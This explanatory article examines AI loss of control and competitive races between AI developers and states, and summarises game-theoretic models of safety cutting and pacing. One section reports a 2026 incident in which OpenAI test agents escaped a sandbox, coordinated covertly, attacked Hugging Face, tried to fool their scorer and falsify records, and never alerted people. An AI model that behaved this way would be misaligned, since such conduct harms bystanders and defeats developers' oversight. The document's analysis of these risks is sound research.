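# Loss of Control and the AI Race: Does Reducing One Danger Raise the Other?

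## What are the two dangers, and why might their remedies conflict?

Two dangers often come up together in debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). One is that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The other is that companies or states racing to build such systems cut safety work to finish first. The natural remedy for loss of control is to slow down and test more. But if one developer slows down, a less careful one may overtake it and end up with the most capable system in the world.

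### Losing control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ on how permanent it must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly requires that there be no clear way to regain control, but it also counts cases where people gradually hand over control and no machine resists them.

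Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared such definitions, found no agreed definition, and proposed three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" causes some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as with human extinction.

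The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets three conditions for severe cases of loss of control. A system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate where it has the access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while others consider extinction plausible.

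Alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend, affects the tendency. It is hard partly because training rewards what developers can measure, and a system may learn something else that earns the same reward. The same report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system whose behaviour conflicts with people's intentions in this way is misaligned, and misalignment matters more as the system becomes more capable.

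### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability. Tens of thousands of AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by themselves) each had to break into a piece of software using only one specified, known flaw. The agents worked in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards so that the scores would reflect what the models could do.

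Some of the agents left the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and was not a target of the test. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had worked out how to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

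Many of the agents had started with a task that was impossible as set. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. These agents looked for a way to cheat. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could trick it into passing them. In their written reasoning, they often recognised that the attack was outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none of these agents did so.

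This was a partial loss of control. For several days the agents acted against OpenAI's wishes and beyond its supervision, but people stopped them. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI later deactivated the model behind most of the activity. The incident looks like a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose, and it does not count as loss of control under the stricter definitions. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* held that AI agents lacked the capacity for the sustained autonomous operation that loss of control would require. That judgement is now out of date, because five months later hundreds of agents were dividing up work over several days.

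The incident is only weak evidence that nobody can contain such models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. In an interview with Booth, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that OpenAI had never truly sealed the sandbox, because it was connected to a service for downloading software. OpenAI states that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

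It also does not show agents plotting against people. METR found many agents researching how to falsify records of their own actions, but almost always to fool the scorer. Attempts to deceive humans were rare and weak. This finding is limited because the investigators had too much text to read themselves and relied on AI agents, which were sometimes unreliable, to analyse most of it. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

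People who accept these facts still interpret them differently. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt to Cotra more than halfway from the test-cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This view relies on a forecast that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within another six months. One reader replied that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. Even if so, a sufficiently capable agent that will attack a bystander to pass a test can do great damage without any wish for power.

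### Two different races

An AI race is competition in which each developer or state gains by reaching advanced AI before its rivals. A race is a condition that makes several bad outcomes more likely, whereas loss of control is itself an outcome. For this reason, Grey and Segerie (2025) class a race as a "risk amplifier" in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. One of the formal models reviewed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

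Experts consider the race about as serious a danger as the systems themselves. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. "Competitive dynamics" and "dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% from competition and 21.5% from dangerous capabilities, with overlapping margins of error. These are averaged opinions, and "dangerous capabilities" covers misuse by people as well as misaligned systems, so the comparison with loss of control is rough.

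The survey's definition of competition lumps together "AI developers or state-like actors". For the question of remedies they need separating.

Companies compete for customers, revenue and investors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. But a company can usually survive coming second, and a government can impose the same rule on every company in its territory and fine those that break it. Customers can also give companies a reason to invest in safety. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that buy access to an AI model bear some of the losses when it fails, so its provider can charge more for a safer one, and competition among those buyers generally raises the provider's spending on safety.

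States compete for economic and military strength, and a state that loses may have to live under a rival's dominance with no later chance to catch up. No court can enforce a promise between states to slow down, so each has to find ways to check whether the other is keeping it. A government that believes its rival is ignoring safety has a reason to ignore it too.

Writers sometimes confuse evidence about the race between companies with evidence about the race between countries. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the United States and China are choosing to spend as little as they can on safety to go as fast as possible, and cites the closure of safety teams at major AI laboratories. But commercial pressure could explain those closures without any contest between governments. The two races do interact, because a law that slows every company in one country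 keeps them from losing ground to a careless domestic rival but may make them more likely to lose ground to a careless foreign one.

### What safety costs, and how much a leader can afford

The safety tax is the extra time, extra money or lost performance involved in building a system safely, and the higher it is, the more tempted developers are to go ahead unsafely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates it with a deliberately hopeless proposal that everyone build AI only at the 2010 level. This would be very safe, but the tax would be so high that many developers would refuse.

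Lead time is how long the leader could stop before the next developer caught up, so it roughly limits how much extra safety work the leader can do without falling behind. A company four months ahead can spend three months on that work and still finish first, as long as its rival does not speed up in the meantime. If the work took six months, the company would lose its lead.

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without stopping all development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes pacing in steps, from a single company's commitments to a global agreement. Pacing by agreement differs from unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down with no promise that its rivals will too.

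### Four possible conflicts

Slowing down may hand the lead to a less careful rival. If the company with the strictest tests stops for six months and its nearest competitor is four months behind, the competitor will lead for two months with weaker tests. How bad that is depends on how much weaker the tests are and whether the competitor later uses anything the stricter company learned during the pause. When the rivals are states, people usually worry about the other side's intentions as well as its carelessness. Amodei fears that if democracies decline to build the technology, they will leave it to authoritarian powers.

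People who mainly fear that a rival will win want to go faster, but racing leaves less time for safety work. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The account relies on emails the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees, and it leaves open whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. It is still an unusually direct record of executives putting a release schedule ahead of a safety request.

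A third conflict is that ending the race may concentrate power. A government that merged its AI companies into one project would stop them racing each other, but it would also leave a single organisation in charge of the most capable systems, with no competitor able to resist it. Grey and Segerie treat concentration of power as a risk in its own right. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards in place. With those safeguards, competition itself no longer exceeded 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether ending a race would concentrate power, and some ways of ending one, such as common rules for many companies, need not do so.

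Finally, sharing safety research may help a leader's rivals catch up, because safety knowledge is hard to separate from knowledge of how to build capable systems. But keeping it secret leaves rivals' systems more dangerous than they need to be. OpenAI showed METR's investigators more than a thousand full transcripts, but removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model from their published report because it considered them intellectual property. The investigators judged that they could still describe nearly everything important to their conclusions.

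Some measures seem to avoid all four. The clearest examples are safety methods with few drawbacks, since a developer can adopt them without falling behind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes one such method, which adds artificially written text about well-behaved AI systems to a model's training data. This improved the model's alignment with only a marginal effect on its general abilities, and it needed no new algorithms, so it fits into the training that companies already do. Customer demand for safer models may also help. Properly disconnecting the computers on which companies run dangerous tests would help too, since it is only somewhat inconvenient and gives rivals no advantage. Audits and fines are less certain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that they raise spending on safety but cut profits and might slow the adoption of AI, which brings back the problem of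 rivals in countries without such rules.

How sharply the remedies conflict therefore varies from case to case. It depends on factors such as how long the lead is, how careless the rival is, how likely it is that a promise can be enforced, and how much a developer must give up for safety. Under what conditions does each of the four conflicts arise?

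## Why does competition lead developers to cut safety?

A developer has a selfish reason to be careful, since it may be among the victims if its AI system gets out of control. Competition weakens that reason because cutting safety can let a developer win a race it would probably have lost, and because being careful doesn't protect it from its rivals' systems. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to work out when these pressures lead developers to cut safety.

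### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that later work extends. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

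Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. A team with enmity 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D, the chance that its own system works. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the leader's system works multiplied by the value it places on a rival's success. Overtaking pays if

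s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e, or to 1 if D/e is greater than 1, before the second team has a reason to overtake. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. For a lead of 0.2 it produces the following results:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

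In the middle row, the leader's safety level is 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to drop to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It would get the same payoff, half of 0.4, by letting the leader win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win at 0.3, and would prefer that payoff of 0.3 to the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader would like to be safer, but in this model it would then lose to a team even less safe than it is now.

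The technology is the same in all three rows. The risk rises from zero to 80% only because the teams dread each other's victory more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity can be high either because two states are already bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. States competing over the next fighter jet have little reason to cut safety, since the loser is only slightly worse off.

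They also suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but some physicists still worried about it until the first test in July 1945. The example is weaker than it looks because Germany had surrendered two months before that test, so fear of losing the race cannot be the whole reason the United States went ahead.

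### More competitors

The model draws each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. When the maximum is high, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so cutting safety seldom changes who wins. If the maximum is 2, enmity is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the paper's formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five. The chance is higher with five because the best two are usually closer in capability than two teams alone would be, and a team with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it.

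Adding teams does not always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, so a disaster requires a weak team to win, which becomes unlikely when there are many teams. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. But adding teams lowers the risk only where capability matters so much that the risk is already small.

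In more recent economic models, firms also move faster when they have more competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adding labs generally makes each lab race harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows.

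Once the number of competing firms passes a certain threshold, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and still invest billions in the technology. They may also invest because they believe their own company is the careful one.

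In the same model, restricting firms' resources, such as computing power, can lower or raise the risk, depending on how many firms there are. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work, but raise it when there are many.

### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

The best-known result of Armstrong and colleagues is that information is dangerous. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and with teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

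| | Nobody's known | Only one's own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Maximum capability 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest because no team knows whether it needs to cut corners to win. When teams know only their own capability, a disaster happens only if the winner is weak, which means every team is weak. When capabilities are public knowledge, a disaster happens only if the top two teams are close. If capabilities vary widely, the top two are more likely to be close than all the teams are to be weak, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If capabilities vary little and enmity is moderate, as in the second row, public knowledge is safer.

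The 2013 abstract of *Racing to the precipice* states without qualification that danger increases the more teams know. The journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) repeats this claim in its abstract, although the paper makes any practical lesson depend on whether more realistic models agree. Even the paper's own formulas contain exceptions to the claim.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the result also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In real research a weaker team may make the discovery first by luck. Their model therefore includes "decisiveness", written m, which measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. The chance that team 1 beats team 2 is

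e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the teams' scores and e is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a score advantage of 0.2, the better team wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better team always wins, and the results for fully informed teams become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

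More decisive races are mostly more dangerous, because giving up the same amount of safety raises a team's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one set of simulations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer below that. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety sharply. If luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety, so the first effect outweighs the second.

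Two Cold War cases illustrate how information about a rival's capabilities can slow or speed up a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles without proving it, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned that their estimates were wrong, they had built 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. Proof of the true numbers might have prevented that build-up. In contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 publicly demonstrated Soviet capability to a close rival and started the space race. Both cases were chosen to fit a model of this effect, and the missile case is about how many weapons states built, not how carefully they built them. The cases are better evidence that information changes how hard states race than that it changes how many safety precautions they take.

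It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology extends an existing one and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. If better AI comes mainly from applying more computing power to known methods, the race is probably fairly decisive, and announcing a narrow lead could be dangerous. This concern applies to labs that announce a lead but keep their findings private. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that publish all their findings at once have no lead to fight over.

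Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, when no team had won the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk of disaster too, the risk rose. Losers tend to be the teams that cut safety most, and each team benefits less from its own precautions when other teams create part of the danger.

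Another extension of the model applies only to states. If autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This result follows from the model's assumptions, which the paper supports only indirectly, with research on how democracies limit casualties in war.

### Waiting until the technology is safer

A team in these models chooses its safety level once. In reality, a developer can often wait, learn more and deploy later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working draft, models two states that face this choice repeatedly. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level by chance in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At the highest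 level, it can deploy with no risk of disaster.

In the Armstrong model with public information, a closer race is always at least as dangerous as a less close one. In this model, the effect depends on the state that is behind. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard is too weak to have much chance of winning even if it cuts safety, it waits, and the danger increases when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an immature version because that is its best chance of winning. This can push the leader to take risks too. In that case the danger falls when the laggard catches up. People in a simple race game also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

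A bigger lead may not always be safer. It gives a careful leader more time, but it may leave a desperate rival with no good option except a gamble, particularly when the rivals are hostile states.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead of the other. They vary the chance that deploying the most powerful available version causes a disaster:

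- Below about 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can be willing to wait.
- Above about 20%, the leader can be willing to wait too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker and safer version.

Research that lowered this chance from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer, but it would also remove both states' reason to wait, making the race as a whole more likely to end in disaster. Economists call this risk compensation. Once the chance is below 17%, however, every further improvement reduces the total risk, because the states are already deploying as boldly as they can. This threshold is higher when enmity is greater, since hostile states deploy boldly even when the technology is quite dangerous. The calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, which real rivals may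 fail to do.

### How unsafe practice spreads

Developers may simply copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best response to a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. Pairs of developers race through a number of steps towards a large prize, earning a little at each step. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers skip them and move faster, at speed s, but risk a setback in which they lose everything they have gained.

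When the race is short, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose that unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60% risk of a setback. If a safe developer racing another safe developer earns 1 on average per step, the approximate payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer earns | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer earns | 1.2 | 0.6 |

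Each developer would earn 1 if both were safe, but only 0.6 if both were unsafe. Yet a developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, so unsafe development spreads and leaves everyone worse off.

With the same payoffs, safety is better for all but unsafe development spreads when p, the risk of a setback, is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Two unsafe developers each earn (1 − p)s and two safe ones each earn 1, so the safe pair does better if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. An unsafe developer earns twice as much against a safe rival, because it takes the whole prize instead of half and leaves the rival nothing. Its earnings against the two kinds of rival add up to 3(1 − p)s, while a safe developer's add up to 1. The strategy with the higher total is more likely to spread, and the unsafe total is higher if p is less than 1 − 1/(3s). For s = 1.5, the dilemma therefore occurs when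 the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues report the same limits.

Above 78%, developers choose safety without any regulation. Between 67% and 78%, the payoffs imply that a developer has no reason to be unsafe as long as its rivals are safe. But distrust can still lead it to cut safety, because it earns nothing by being safe if a rival is unsafe.

Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk of a setback is below 33%, unsafe development is better for everyone and regulation would do harm. This does not carry over to loss of control, because "everyone" means the developers, and in the basic model an unsafe developer that suffers a setback loses only its own gains. For short races, the limits stay the same when the developers share the damage, but the calculation still leaves out the public. A one-in-three risk that may be reasonable for a company that could lose a product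 is plainly unreasonable if people outside the company could die.

The length of the race and the number of developers also matter for regulation. In a very long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, so safe strategies usually prevail, and developers may even be more cautious than is good for them. When more developers join a short race, unsafe development spreads against the common interest under a wider range of conditions, because it is more likely that one of them will cut corners and win.

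In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) instead placed simulated developers in networks where a few have many connections and most have few. Unsafe development then spread much less, which suggests that persuading a few influential developers could change the behaviour of many. But these simulations had at least 100 developers, whereas the race that matters most for loss of control is between only a handful of frontier companies, those that train the most capable models of their time.

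### How well do the models fit AI?

Most of the pressure in these models comes from a prize that only one developer can win. For states, this would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner of an AI race could gain such an advantage. The paper warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Because officials act on their beliefs, a mistaken belief in a decisive prize creates as much pressure as a correct one.

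Companies can usually survive coming second, and sometimes benefit from it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies deploy too early when being first is very profitable, and that this is more likely if their technologies are similar. But a company may also delay so that it can learn from a rival's experience. Models with a single winner therefore fit companies best if their leaders expect AGI to put one company permanently ahead.

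Assuming a one-off choice leaves out promises, threats and retaliation. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms adjust their pace over time. But repetition does not always help. Han and colleagues include developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. In short races, these developers do no better against unsafe rivals than developers that are always safe, because the rival is already ahead by the time they respond. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the two players choose when to deploy but not how much to spend on safety research, since safety knowledge grows at the same fixed rate for both.

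The assumption that safety always slows development is the most open to challenge. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that the design giving a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also reduce certain shared risks. They claim only that trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying. Some AI safety work improves the product, because customers have little use for an agent that cheats on its tasks. Some takes almost no time or money, like the addition to training data described earlier. But other precautions, such as months of testing before a release, clearly take time.

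Rules can also change what a developer gains by cutting corners. Grey and Segerie compare AI with the drug industry, where companies do not race to the bottom in the same way. Skipping safety work does not get a drug to market sooner. A company that skimps on trials risks having its drug refused, and it may have to pay enormous damages if the drug harms people. Doctors and patients also strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. Grey and Segerie argue that AI has few such checks, partly because customers find it hard to judge how safe a model is.

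In the Armstrong model, a lower safety tax could substantially reduce the risk of disaster. If complete safety lowered a team's score by only half as much, the second team would gain less by cutting corners, and the leader could adopt twice as much safety, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%.

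## When will rivals slow down of their own accord?

In most of the models so far, a developer decides only once, so it cannot respond when a rival slows down. Real companies watch one another, can change speed at any time, and share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would ruin them all. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Could fear of disaster slow such companies down without an enforceable agreement?

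When rivals will slow down of their own accord depends partly on the hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard of h a year, the probability of a disaster within T years is 1 − e^(−hT). At h = 0.2, this is 18% after one year and 63% after five. If the hazard never falls and the race never stops, disaster is eventually certain.

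### A race against a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability, A, is the total of its past speeds, so one unit is what it develops in a year at full speed.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that people know how to handle. It rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face the same hazard, and a disaster would end the profits of both for good. Pausing does not end the danger until the threshold catches up, because the system that passed it still exists.

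Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate r.

Suppose that the firms start level with each other at the threshold, and that the hazard above it is a constant λ. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β but they face the hazard throughout. If both pace themselves at speed g, they stay exactly at the threshold, so their profits grow more slowly but they face no danger. As a multiple of current annual profit, the two choices are worth:

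- racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))
- pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth more to both firms when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by slowing down.

For example, if α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.25, pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. Racing is worth 10 if the hazard is 0.05 a year but 4 if it is 0.2. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1.

### When pacing can last

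Pacing is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but one might do better still by racing while its rival paces. In this model, however, each firm sees the other's capability immediately, so if both are ready to race as soon as the other speeds up, a firm that breaks away gains no lead. At a hazard of 0.2, its payoff falls from 6.67 under pacing to 4 in a race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that pacing is an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the same cutoff as in the comparison of payoffs.

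But racing can also be an equilibrium at the same hazard. If a rival is going to race anyway, its progress will reduce a firm's profit whether or not the firm slows down. The firm therefore gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing, rather than (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing reduces the hazard only while the firm is ahead, because the hazard depends on the more capable system. Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in the example.

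| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 6.67 | Racing only |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 6.67 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.2, the firms can get stuck racing. Each would prefer that both slow down, as Hassabis and Amodei said they would, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone.

At 0.05 both firms prefer to race, so they are not stuck. If they do race, there is an even chance of a disaster within 14 years. They accept this risk because they lose only their own profits in a disaster, and at a discount rate of 0.25 a dollar of profit 14 years away is worth about three cents today. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

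Fast-growing profits make restraint harder. If two racing firms could double their profits every year and g were still 0.5, pacing would require a hazard of about 0.35 a year, or a 29% chance of disaster within a year. The comparison is rough because the model lets profits grow forever, which makes sense only if firms discount the future faster than profits grow.

Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the safety threshold, they would face a long period of danger without growth while safety caught up. At a hazard of 0.2 in the example, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will keep racing if they are more than about one year of full-speed development past the threshold. If they are closer to it, they will pause for up to two years. A large lead can also discourage restraint. At the same hazard, a leader at the threshold would choose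 racing over waiting only if its rival were more than about 2.7 years behind.

Safety research can make pacing easier or harder in this model, depending on what it changes. It helps if it makes the threshold rise faster. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the hazard needed for pacing from 0.1 to 0.04, because the firms give up less growth by staying safe. But if research only makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, it can remove the firms' reason to stay below it. Cutting the hazard there from 0.2 to 0.08 would leave racing as the only equilibrium of the kind in the table. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation.

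Even when firms cooperate, they may not choose the safest arrangement if a riskier one is more profitable. Under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing at some risk than by pacing. The example meets these conditions at a hazard of 0.2.

### Hidden progress and distrust

Companies often know little about the systems their rivals are using internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider a firm that deploys each system L years after building it, and whose rival sees the system only when it is deployed. The firm can race in secret for L years and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. If both race from then on, the first firm keeps that lead and the extra profit until disaster strikes.

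In the example, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can still last:

| Hazard per year | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.9 years |
| 0.15 | 2.4 years |
| 0.2 | 5.9 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

In the model, secrecy makes pacing only slightly harder. A one-year delay raises the hazard needed for pacing from 0.1 to about 0.12. But the model omits an important part of the problem by assuming that a system is harmless until its developer deploys it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal test. Hidden systems can therefore add to the danger directly, as well as giving a company a secret lead.

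Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could reduce the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research. But with any delay, both firms racing can still be an equilibrium even at a high hazard, under a weaker test of equilibrium than the one above. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

*Racing to Ruin* deals with firms that stop for good, and it assumes that the danger ends when they do. The hazard can rise as the technology advances. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends by the time the hazard outweighs a firm's own gain from continuing, though that may be very late. With the profit function and the values of α and β above, the firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5 a year, about a 39% chance of disaster within a year. Both would have been better off stopping together at 0.2.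 But if one firm stopped at any hazard between 0.2 and 0.5, its rival would still gain from continuing and so would carry on.

If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, it is possible that neither will ever stop. Distrust is worse, as Fudenberg and Koh show with a model in which each firm can suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would gladly stop together.

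The paper's numerical example uses a hazard of 1, which gives a race a 63% chance of ending in disaster in each period. If news of a stop takes two periods on average to arrive, the firms race to disaster when each thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. This threshold is low, but the example assumes a technology so dangerous that a rational firm has almost every reason to stop.

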